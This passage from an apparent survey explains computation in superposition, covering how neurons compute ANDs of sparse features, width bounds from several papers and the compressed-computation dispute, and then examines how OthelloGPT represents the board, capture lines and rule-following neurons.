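The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when neither feature is present, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are. An AND of three facts works the same way with a bias of −2. Each AND therefore needs a nonlinearity, which the neurons supply in an MLP layer. The number of possible ANDs grows much faster than the number of features. An Othello board has 128 facts of the form "this square holds a disc of this player", which make 8,128 pairs. Computing the AND of every pair takes 8,128 neurons if each neuron computes one, whereas storing the facts takes at most 128 dimensions.

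### How one neuron cancels another's interference

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute with shared neurons. It received a set of features with values between −1 and 1, most of them zero at any one time, and had to output the absolute value of each. Two neurons are enough for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution.

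The team then gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. When the features were common, each neuron served one feature. When they were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate levels, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic while a few others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller weights. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would mistake it for monosemantic.

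Some neurons shared two features unequally. In the team's example, a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature a and −1/2 for feature b, and output weights of 1/2 toward |a| and 2 toward |b|. It responds to positive values of a and negative values of b, so other neurons must handle the opposite signs. If b = −1 and a is absent, the neuron outputs 0.5, which makes the output for b correct and the output for a only 0.25 too high. But if a = 1 and b is absent, the neuron outputs 2, and the output for b is 4 instead of 0.

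A second neuron cancels this large error. It responds to positive values of a and pushes the output for b strongly downward. Suppose that it outputs a and that its weight toward the output for b is −5:

| a, b | First neuron | Output for a | Output for b, first neuron only | Output for b, both neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |

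In the first row the total for b is 4 − 5 = −1, and a ReLU on the output turns it into the correct value of 0. The cancellation doesn't have to be exact, since any negative total gives the same result. The network misses b in the last row, where both features are present, but this seldom happens if the features are rare.

This pattern explained most, but not all, of the shared weights in the network the team examined. The example is also simpler than a layer inside a real network, because each input and output has its own coordinate and only the neurons are shared.

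### Reading every AND from shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons a layer needs to make every pairwise AND of n yes-or-no features readable. In their design, each neuron connects to a small random share q of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are present. To read "a AND b", one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both a and b. If only a and b are present, each of those neurons outputs 1, so their average is 1.

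Errors come from neurons that connect to a third feature as well as the pair being read. Suppose a and c are present and b is absent. Among the neurons that connect to both a and b, a share q also connect to c and output 1, so the reading for a and b is about q when it should be 0. A small q keeps this error small, but it also leaves few neurons connected to each pair, about q²m of the layer's m neurons. A wide layer can have a small q and still have enough neurons for each pair.

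The design depends on few features being present together. The table gives the average reading of "a AND b" for q = 0.1.

| Features present in total | a and b absent | Only a present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

With 30 features present, as on a half-full Othello board, almost every neuron is active whether or not a and b are present. Each of the two then adds about 0.9 to the reading regardless of the other, so the average acts as a sum and hardly detects the AND. Lowering q to 0.01 fixes this, giving readings of 0.04, 0.29 and 1.28. But then only one neuron in 10,000 connects to a given pair, so a layer would need 100,000 neurons to have ten per pair. For the 128 disc facts, giving each of the 8,128 ANDs its own neuron would take far fewer neurons.

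The savings appear when n is very large. For a fixed limit on the number of features present, Hänni and colleagues prove that the required width grows only as a power of log n if each input has its own coordinate, and roughly as √n if the inputs overlap. Both results describe growth rates, and the quantities involved are large. Shi and colleagues note that the logarithmic factor in the first result is already about 25 billion for a million features, before any constants. That is still less than the 500 billion pairs of features, but the result is no guide to a layer with a few thousand neurons.

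Another theorem in the same paper shows that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs of sparse features linearly readable, even before training. For each pair, the readout adds the activations of neurons on which the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. So if a probe reads "e4 is the opponent's and e5 is mine" from an MLP layer, the network may have learned to compute that AND, or the layer may only have mixed the two facts together.

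The number of features present also matters when every AND has its own neuron and only the stored facts overlap. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions the stored vector then needs, assuming random feature directions and k features present out of n. When k is small compared with n, about 2k·ln n dimensions are enough to get every AND right with high probability, provided the neurons' bias is well chosen. With their adjustment for finite sizes, the general formula gives about 740 dimensions for 10 features present out of a million, and about 1,840 for 30 out of 128. The second figure is a rough extrapolation, because the theory assumes that n is much larger than k, but it still suggests that random overlap is a poor way to store disc facts, which would fit into 128 dimensions without overlap.

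### Why computing takes more width than storing

If only a few of N features are present at once, a network can store which ones they are in a number of dimensions proportional to log N. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing those N features can require far more, about √(N log N) neurons.

Their proof counts possible tasks. In a fixed network design, the weights determine which N ANDs the network computes and in which order. N ANDs can be ordered in N! ways (N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N). Each order is a different function and needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N log N. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, m² must grow at least as fast as N log N. The proof also covers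 networks that are wrong on some inputs.

For the 8,128 pairs of disc facts, log₂(N!) is about 94,000 bits, which a single square matrix with 8 bits per weight could hold with about 110 neurons. Under these assumptions, the network needs at least that many neurons, though 110 may not be enough. This lower bound is far more than storing the features requires, but far less than the 8,128 neurons needed to give each AND its own.

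Adler and Shavit also design a network that comes close to the bound. It computes any such list exactly with about √N·log N neurons, even when its inputs and outputs are themselves in superposition, as long as at most two inputs are present. Allowing v inputs multiplies the width by a factor that grows like v·2ᵛ. This makes the design impractical for boards with 30 discs, where the factor is about 32 billion.

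Hänni and colleagues need only about √n neurons for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is below Adler and Shavit's lower bound, because their network computes one fixed collection of ANDs and they do not count the weights that read the answers out. The bound applies to a design that must be able to produce every list in a large family. As Shi and colleagues stress, it does not limit a network for one particular function. The rules of Othello are one such function, and a regular one, since the same patterns recur all over the board.

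Both papers concern yes-or-no features and show what some setting of the weights can or cannot do, but not what training finds. Adler and Shavit report that their later work with Dan Alistarh found one of their techniques in small trained networks. This technique, from the low-traffic part of their design, gives each AND its own random set of neurons and routes the two inputs to them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks on all pairwise ANDs and found a simple, dense circuit that reuses its neurons. So training can lead to shared computation, though not necessarily the kind that theorists designed.

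### The compressed-computation dispute

A series of three papers shows how hard it can be to recognize shared computation in a trained network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely present features. Its mean squared error was lower than if it had given 50 features a neuron each and ignored the other 50, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

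Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The network had a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, in which the 100 features had fixed random directions. There was room for all of them at right angles, but random directions overlap slightly and so cause interference. The network's target was x + ReLU(x), and the residual stream delivered a slightly contaminated copy of x. The neurons therefore had to produce

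ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M makes up for the contamination by mixing the features linearly.

This made it possible to train the same neurons with and without the mixing term. Ignoring half the features gives a loss of 0.0833 per feature, after dividing by the probability that a feature is present. The network did no better than this when features were rare and M was set to zero. A network trained with the mixing term returned to this baseline when training continued without it, so the term did more than help training find a better solution. The gain also grew with the size of the random mixing, up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues then built weights from M alone, which reproduced the general pattern but not the full gain, so the mechanism is only partly understood. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, the evidence against the original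 interpretation is strong, because the network lost its whole advantage when one linear term was removed.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the 50 neurons and 100 features but removed the residual connection and changed the loss. When trained on squared error, the network again learned half the features perfectly and did not learn the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 1/28 of what it would have been from learning only half the features perfectly. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly across features, and the results barely changed across random starts.

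A higher exponent favors sharing neurons, because sharing produces many small errors while ignoring a feature produces a large one. For example, one error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers sum to 1 and 0.01 respectively.

Under squared error, this network gains nothing by sharing neurons between features. Its outputs are fixed weighted sums of 50 neuron activations, so across the 100 inputs with a single positive feature they span at most 50 dimensions, while the correct answers span 100. If each feature has value 1, the lowest possible total squared error over these inputs is 50, which the network already achieves by computing 50 features and ignoring the other 50. The storage model in the previous section could gain from sharing under squared error because it had a final ReLU to remove interference. This network has only a linear readout,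 which also offered no gain in the earlier example of two features in one dimension.

Under the fourth-power loss, each feature has large positive weights, around 0.34, to between 5 and 7 neurons, and slightly negative weights to the others. Each neuron is shared by between 10 and 12 features. The features' sets of neurons overlap little, so the output layer can identify a feature by which neurons are active together. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another. For every pair of features with the same number of neurons, the second feature had the strongest output. They also rebuilt the network from the sets of neurons and three numbers: one weight for neurons inside a feature's set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 13 percent higher.

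Because its neurons are shared, the network returns on average only about 0.81 of a feature's correct value, which limits leakage onto the outputs of absent features. It is still the best-supported case in the series, because its error is even and its mechanism passes an intervention test. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Conjunctions on a game board

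None of these papers studied a network trained on a game, so applying their results to one requires inference. Much of a game-playing network's computation consists of ANDs. In Othello, every capture line (a playable square, a direction and a number of discs to flip) is an AND like the one for the move to e3. A move is legal if at least one capture line from its square is complete.

These ANDs combine common facts into rarer ones. If three independent facts were each true a third of the time, all three would be true on 1 board in 27. By the reasoning of the previous section, a completed capture line is therefore a better candidate for sharing neurons than the disc facts it depends on. Computing it is difficult because the many other discs on the board can activate a neuron that takes input from many squares. A neuron that takes input only from the squares of one line avoids this problem.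 A few neurons can also avoid it if each one serves lines that can't be complete at the same time.

The game also requires far fewer distinctions than the theorems do. A network has to compute only the ANDs in the game's rules, not the AND of every possible pair. A network that predicts legal moves also doesn't have to distinguish between two capture lines that make the same move legal. One neuron could respond to both without causing an error, and it would count as polysemantic only if the lines were listed as separate features.

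These toy networks can't show whether training a move predictor leads to one neuron per rule or to a shared code. Move predictors usually train on the probability they give to the correct move, which is neither of the losses compared here, and their later layers can clean up interference that a single layer could not. To find out how much their neurons need to share, researchers would have to measure the trained predictors and count the conjunctions the game requires.

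## How many features does Othello need, and does OthelloGPT have room for them?

The rules of Othello are short and exact, so we can list the facts that a predictor of legal moves might use and compare their number with the network's width. OthelloGPT's residual stream has more than enough dimensions for each fact about the board to have its own, but not enough for each capture line. A single MLP layer has enough neurons for the capture lines.

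### The game and the network

Othello begins with two black and two white discs on the four center squares. A move flips every line of opposing discs that it traps, so a disc can change color many times before the game ends. Discs never leave the board, so the players have 60 squares to fill.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's input doesn't show who made a move, which squares are neighbors or that there is a board. The network has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that it has about 25 million parameters, with 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer.

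After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with c5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 percent.

Because the training moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, whether the move is good or bad. Representing strategy would not improve the network's predictions, so it should need far fewer features than a network that learns to win.

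### How researchers found the board

Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, little better than the 27 to 29 percent they misclassified on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, compared with more than 25 percent on the untrained network. The team concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

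Linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labeled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabeled the discs of the player about to move as "mine" and the opponent's as "yours". Linear probes then classified 91 percent of squares correctly at the earliest layer tested, 99 percent by the middle of the network and 99.6 percent at best. With black and white as labels, their accuracy never exceeded 75 percent.

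A little algebra explains the difference. Let color be +1 for black and −1 for white, let turn be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let ownership be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

color = turn × ownership

A linear probe can add features but can't multiply them. Because the turn alternates, ownership alone doesn't predict a disc's color over a whole game. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes read turn and ownership separately and multiplied them to get color. Representing ownership rather than color also lets the network use the same weights for both players, because swapping the color of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's.

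Could a linear probe get these scores merely by keeping track of who placed which disc? *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training probes on a list of disc placements that ignored all flips:

| Labels | Probe on placements alone | Probe on the residual stream | Probe on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.8% | 74.5% | 76.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 80.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |

Using the residual stream instead of the placements alone didn't improve the probe's accuracy when discs were labelled black and white, but improved it by 18 percentage points when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". That gain requires information about which discs were flipped, so the network has already done a substantial part of the computation behind the board state that the probe reads out.

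Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the residual stream at every layer and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This reduced errors, counted as illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed, from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per position.

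Later work supports the linear result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy at each layer and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

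The residual stream contains more than the board. Nanda and colleagues could also read which discs the last move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 97 percent. Subtracting a square's "flipped" direction changed the predicted moves as expected, although less cleanly than the board edits did. There were 0.49 errors with this change, compared with 1.69 without it. Singh and colleagues added probes for which square a player had just filled.

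### Counting the features

The counts that follow are arithmetic from the rules and the probe labels, not measurements of the network.

Each of the 64 squares is empty, "mine" or "yours", which makes 192 possible facts about the board. Two directions are enough to represent the three states of a square, so the board needs 128. Another 64 directions for "just played" and 64 for "flipped" bring the total to 256, half the width of the residual stream. This is a slight overcount, because the four center squares are never empty, nobody plays on them, and no move can flip a disc in a corner. Leaving out these 12 impossible cases gives 244.

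To count the capture lines, suppose that d squares lie beyond a given square in some direction. A capture needs at least one opponent's disc and then one of the player's own, so it can flip from 1 to d − 1 discs, and each possible number is a separate line. The eight squares in a row have 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 21 lines to the right. A diagonal of length L has (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 lines each way, which gives 21 for the longest diagonal and 15, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for the shorter ones. Each shorter length occurs twice, so a set of parallel diagonals has 21 + 2 × 35 = 91 lines in each direction.

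| Part of the board | Calculation | Capture lines |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 8 rows × 2 directions × 21 | 336 |
| Columns | 8 columns × 2 directions × 21 | 336 |
| Diagonals | 4 directions × 91 | 364 |
| All 64 squares | | 1,036 |
| Center squares, which are full from the start | 4 × 19 | −76 |
| The 60 playable squares | | 960 |

That is an average of 16 lines per playable square. The count assumes the "mine" and "yours" code. A black and white code would need a version of each line for each player, making 1,920 lines in total.

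Shorter lists of features would also be enough, because a model can predict legal moves without distinguishing between the lines that make the same move legal. There are 304 combinations of a playable square and a direction in which a capture is possible, so a list with one feature per combination is less than a third as long as the list of lines. The shortest list for the output has 60 features, one for the legality of each playable square.

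Whether superposition is forced depends on which of these lists the network represents:

| Features that one layer represents | Number | More than 512 dimensions? | More than 2,048 neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board state | 128 | No | No |
| Board state, "just played" and "flipped" | 256 | No | No |
| Those 256 and the legality of each square | 316 | No | No |
| Those 256 and captures by square and direction | 560 | Yes | No |
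| Capture lines alone | 960 | Yes | No |
| Those 256 and all capture lines | 1,216 | Yes | No |
| Every pair of the 128 disc facts | 8,128 | Yes | Yes |

The rules don't require the residual stream to hold the longer lists. A neuron can detect a capture line and directly raise the score of the corresponding move, so the stream receives only the combined score for each square. Individual lines would need their own directions only if a later layer had to tell them apart. The 64 "flipped" facts are enough to keep track of the board. Judging by the counts, OthelloGPT probably doesn't need superposition in either its residual stream or its MLP layers. Nanda also thinks the network is probably larger than the task requires.

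The space needed also seems to depend on how many features are present at once. Complete capture lines are fairly rare, so storing them with overlap would take few dimensions. If 15 of the 960 lines were complete in a typical position (a figure chosen for illustration), the formula of Guo, Liu and Gore, E log(n/E), would give a critical width of about 62 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The residual stream could then hold all 960 lines in superposition if the network had a use for them there.

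Disc facts are poor candidates for overlap because dozens are true at the same time, as the earlier estimate for random directions suggested. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) that a single linear map can read back every combination of features only if the width is nearly quadratic in the number present. For 30 discs the square is 900, which exceeds OthelloGPT's width of 512. The comparison is rough, since the result covers the worst case and leaves out constants. Still, it makes heavy compression of the board facts unlikely in a network where linear probes read them almost perfectly.

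The network may also use features that the rules don't suggest. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onward, OthelloGPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board state. They suspect that it takes shortcuts late in the game, perhaps by combining "empty" with something like "surrounded by my discs". Editing the board representation still changed its late-game predictions as expected, so the shortcuts would work alongside that representation rather than replace it. Such features would lengthen every list in the table by an unknown amount.

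### How much sharing chance would produce

Even with 2,048 neurons for 960 lines, some lines could end up on the same neuron by accident. If each line settled on a random neuron in one layer, the formula for chance collisions, n(n − 1)/(2m), would give

960 × 959 / (2 × 2,048) ≈ 225 pairs

About 359 of the 960 lines, or 37 percent, would share a neuron with at least one other line. If the network divided the lines evenly between two layers, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would fall to about 112.

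These figures are a baseline, and the trained network may differ from them. Unlike an input to the toy model behind the formula, an Othello position can have several features present at once, so training may separate some of the colliding lines. The network may also use several neurons for one line or one neuron for several related lines. Barez and colleagues regard accidental sharing as a mechanism that may operate alongside superposition. A neuron in OthelloGPT that responds to two unrelated lines is therefore not evidence of a shortage of neurons, because a few hundred lines could share neurons by accident even in a layer with more than twice as many neurons as lines.

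### What the probe directions reveal about overlap

Counting features can show that overlap is avoidable, but we need to measure their directions to find out whether the network avoids it. The most obvious way is to measure the angles between the probe directions for different squares. These angles are hard to interpret because a probe learns a direction for reading a feature, which can differ from the direction the network uses to store it.

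Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1) is 0.6. To read the first feature without interference from the second, a probe must use a direction at right angles to the second, such as (1, −0.75). A probe for the second feature must likewise use a direction at right angles to the first, such as (0, 1.25). The cosine similarity of these two probe directions is −0.6, which has the opposite sign to that of the features. Noise and correlations in the data shift the probe directions further.

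*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) comes closest to describing the geometry. Ordinary linear probes treat the 192 combinations of square and state separately. The paper's probe learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them to score a statement such as "e4 is mine". With 52 dimensions per square and 2 per state, it reduces the residual stream to 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions and identifies the state of 99 percent of squares. Ordinary probes compressed without this structure need 120 dimensions to match that accuracy, and with 80 they reach only 85 percent.

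Reading the board takes between a fifth and a quarter of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. The 120 dimensions are close to the 124 expected from the rules, excluding the impossible "empty" states of the center squares. The structured probe needs fewer, partly because the squares are related and partly because 99 percent accuracy allows some error.

In the 52-dimensional version, the vectors for nearby squares overlap. About 60 percent of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to neighboring squares on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54 percent of the variance in the cosine similarity of their vectors. In a control where random vectors replaced OthelloGPT's activations, distance explained 24 percent, so the network contributes some of this structure.

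The compression that Lee and colleagues describe as superposition takes place in their probe. With 52 numbers per square, the probe can't give all 64 squares mutually perpendicular vectors. When the team allowed 64 numbers, the probe reproduced the ordinary linear probes almost exactly. In a related version with separate vectors for rows and columns and enough room for all of them, the row vectors were nearly perpendicular. The vectors also aren't unique, because the map from the residual stream can compensate for a change in them. The team shows that the board facts can be compressed a little further, but explicitly does not claim that OthelloGPT uses this structure.

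*MetaOthello* (2026) compared directions between games instead of between squares. It trained 512-dimensional networks on a mixture of classic Othello and a variant with different rules, then fitted separate probes for each game. For one variant, the two games' directions for the same fact, such as "c3 is mine", had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For another variant, the similarity was about 0.67, but a single rotation of the whole set of directions raised it above 0.90 in most layers. In the first case, the network appears to have reused one set of board directions for both games. A second game therefore need not double the number of features, which is a reason not to estimate n by adding up tasks.

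### Does the network keep a second copy?

A network might store the same fact in more than one place, which would use up room that was counted as free. Nanda saw hints of redundancy in OthelloGPT and attributed them to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes backup copies useful.

Singh and colleagues tested the board representation for such copies. For each square, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes were 99.4 percent accurate on 10,000 other games. The differences between a probe's scores for the three states depend on only two directions in the stream. When they removed those two directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, it was 33 percent accurate, no better than guessing among the three states. They concluded that the representation is unique.

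A drop all the way to chance, if the result is right, would also suggest that each square's directions hardly overlap with anything else that varies. When a feature overlaps with others, its storage direction differs from its reading direction, so removing the reading direction leaves a trace of the feature. In the example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), removing the first feature's reading direction, (1, −0.75), leaves a single number, 0.6·f1 + f2. A new probe for the first feature could still do better than chance, because that feature has a weight of 0.6 in the remaining number.

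However, 33 percent is suspiciously low. Li and colleagues found that always guessing "empty" is right for 53 percent of squares, and a new probe should do at least that well. The figure would make more sense if the accuracy weighted all three states equally, but Singh and colleagues don't say whether it did. Even then, a new probe should do somewhat better than 33 percent, because the team apparently left the directions for neighboring squares in place, and the states of those squares help predict the state of the one being tested. The test is good evidence against a complete second copy that a linear probe could read, but it doesn't rule out nonlinear copies. It is weak evidence against overlap until someone repeats it and reports how often each of the three states occurs.

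### Squares that don't matter for the next move

In many positions, flipping a particular disc would not change which moves are legal. A network that stored only what it needed for the next prediction could ignore such squares, and would then use fewer than 128 board facts at any moment. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) investigates whether this happens.

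They distinguish three ways in which training can teach a network the state of a square:

1. Direct learning: the state helps to predict the next move.
2. Pre-caching: the state doesn't help now, but attention layers at later moves can fetch it from the current position.
3. Circuit sharing: the network uses the same weights at every move, so weights that learned to track the square when it mattered also track it when it doesn't.

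To separate the three, the team trained a network, fitted linear probes to it, then retrained it from the same starting weights with the games in the same order. At each step of the second run, they split the weight update into three parts and measured how far each part moved the network toward its final representation of a square. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals. Positive values mean progress toward the final representation.

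| Source of learning | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The network learned to represent even the squares that didn't affect the next move, mostly through circuit sharing and to a lesser extent through pre-caching. But it represented them less well than the relevant squares, with lower probe accuracy at every layer and a gap that grew with depth. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the team computed the influences only for the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

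The feature count should therefore include every square on the board, even those that are irrelevant at the moment. Probe scores may also be imperfect because training gave the network little reason to store some facts accurately, even when it has plenty of dimensions for them.

Rofin and colleagues used a smaller network than OthelloGPT, with 6 layers, 256 dimensions and 1,024 neurons per MLP layer. The 256 facts about the board, the last move and its flips would take up all 256 dimensions of its residual stream. If the same layer also held the legality of 60 squares, some directions would have to overlap. The 960 capture lines would still fit into an MLP layer, but the expected number of chance collisions would double to about 450. Comparing the directions for the same facts in this network and in OthelloGPT would show whether halving the width makes them overlap more, which the 2026 study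 did not set out to measure.

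## What do the individual neurons of OthelloGPT respond to?

An MLP layer of OthelloGPT has enough neurons to give each of the 960 capture lines its own neuron, but training may still spread one line over several neurons or assign several lines to one neuron. To find out, researchers first examined a few neurons at a time by hand, and later fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. Many neurons follow short rules about a few squares, but researchers don't yet know how many follow only one rule.

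### Neurons that researchers read by hand

The best-known example is neuron 1393 in layer 5, or L5N1393 (researchers number the layers from 0 to 7). Nanda found it after noticing that it and some other neurons fired on every other move, on odd moves in some games and on even moves in others. On odd moves, L5N1393 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even moves to the same squares with the colors swapped. In these studies, the letter gives the row and the number, from 0 to 7, gives the column.

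This neuron responds when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own, a capture line that makes C0 a legal move. A researcher who labeled discs as black or white, rather than "mine" or "yours", would have called the neuron polysemantic, because the same pattern would count as two, one for each color the player could be playing.

Even with the right list, the match is imperfect. Nearly all of the neuron's high activations occur on boards with this line, but it stays inactive on many other boards with the line. Its output also slightly raises the score of D1, which can't be a legal move while a disc is on it. The neuron may depend on another condition that nobody has identified, or it may have a second function.

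Another neuron, L1N421, helps the network keep track of who owns which disc. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces it through 50 games. The case study started from a position where the linear probe's reading of C4 changed from undecided after layer 0 to "yours", the correct answer, after layer 1. L1N421 contributed about 37 percent of that change. It appears to follow this rule:

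If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, push B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours".

A4 is on the top edge of the board, with B4, C4 and D4 below it in that order. The labels are relative to the player about to move, so discs that the last player captured count as "yours". The rule is a shortcut because L1N421 checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied. A move to A4 captures those two squares only if both held the other player's discs and the mover already had a disc at the far end of the line, on D4 or further down.

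In 6 of the 50 games, B4 or C4 was empty when a player moved to A4, and L1N421 did not fire. It fired in the other 44. Both squares were "yours" in 37 of those games. In the remaining 7, the neuron pushed the representation of at least one square in the wrong direction, and the probe's readings took longer to become correct, in the slowest cases until layer 4. The case study explains most of the games in which L1N421 did not fire by the activity of a layer 0 neuron, L0N377, which fires when A4 is played before B4 and suppresses L1N421.

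The rule is clear, but it accounts for only 20 to 25 percent of the change in the reading of C4, because only about 60 percent of L1N421's activation came from the move to A4. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to the change, and they also push several squares in the same column toward "yours". So even where a neuron seems to have one meaning, the network may not have a separate neuron for each fact.

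### The bag-of-heuristics account

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, propose that the network computes the board state by adding up many rules like this one. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is usually right, and other rules correct its mistakes. As evidence, they show that the probe's reading of a square often rises and falls several times in the early layers. They can't rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

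Their evidence on legal moves is more systematic. They treated each neuron as an on-off detector and compared it with the capture lines on 60,000 boards. They found 610 neurons that detected a set of lines with an F1 score above 0.99, meaning very few misses or false alarms. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 percent of 1,036 lines. Including all neurons with an F1 score above 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6 percent, or about 939 lines. The total includes the 76 impossible lines for moves to the center squares. If those 76 are all among the uncovered lines, the neurons cover nearly all of the 960 lines that can occur.

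However, this search could not find the most interesting kind of polysemantic neuron, one that detects lines for two different moves. Either accidental sharing or a shortage of neurons would produce this kind. Lin and colleagues counted a neuron only if all its lines made the same move legal, and that is why the 610 neurons they found each serve one move. The filter was reasonable because some neurons are active on every board and would otherwise count as perfect detectors of all lines at once.

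The team's ablation test has a similar gap, because they tested each neuron only on games containing its own lines. Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03 points. That suggests a specific effect, but the test could have missed a second role in other positions. In layer 7, removing a neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 points on average. Those neurons lower the probabilities of legal moves, which may help to keep them equal.

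Lin and colleagues also describe "clock neurons", which respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count is useful because a corner can't be a legal move in the first few turns, but a list of features drawn from squares and capture lines would not include it.

One reader of the post argued that a bag of local rules need not be different from an algorithm. A short program with a few nested loops also performs a long series of local checks, and if a computer ran them all at once, they could look like a mass of unrelated rules. Another reader pointed out that the network has few alternatives. It can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers, too late for the layers that would do the updating. Even a general rule for captures would have to run separately at every place on the board, so a rule that fits in one sentence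 can still add hundreds of detectors to a count of features.

Lin and colleagues worry that OthelloGPT is much too large for its task and so has room to memorize many heuristics. They suggest that a smaller network might have to store features in superposition, and propose training networks of several sizes to test this.

### Do single neurons flip the discs?

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested the account on the discs that each move flips. The project began with a promising neuron, L1N1411, which, judging by its weights, responds when a player moves to F5, G6 or H7 and captures everything on the diagonal back to C2. In one game, it corrected the reading of D3, a square on that diagonal, from "mine" to "yours".

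Maar then defined a rule for every combination of an end square, a direction and a number of flipped discs. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, but some had many, especially in later layers. For each move, Maar left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged, set all the others to their averages, and checked whether the same "flipped" readings changed as in the intact network. This worked no better than setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons were left unchanged.

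Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. The evidence is mild because the experiment covered one family of rules, the threshold was loose, and Maar checked the code thoroughly on only one example and couldn't rule out a bug. The test was also demanding, because L1N421 shares its work with other neurons and relies on later ones to correct its errors, and a network of such neurons would fail as soon as most were switched off.

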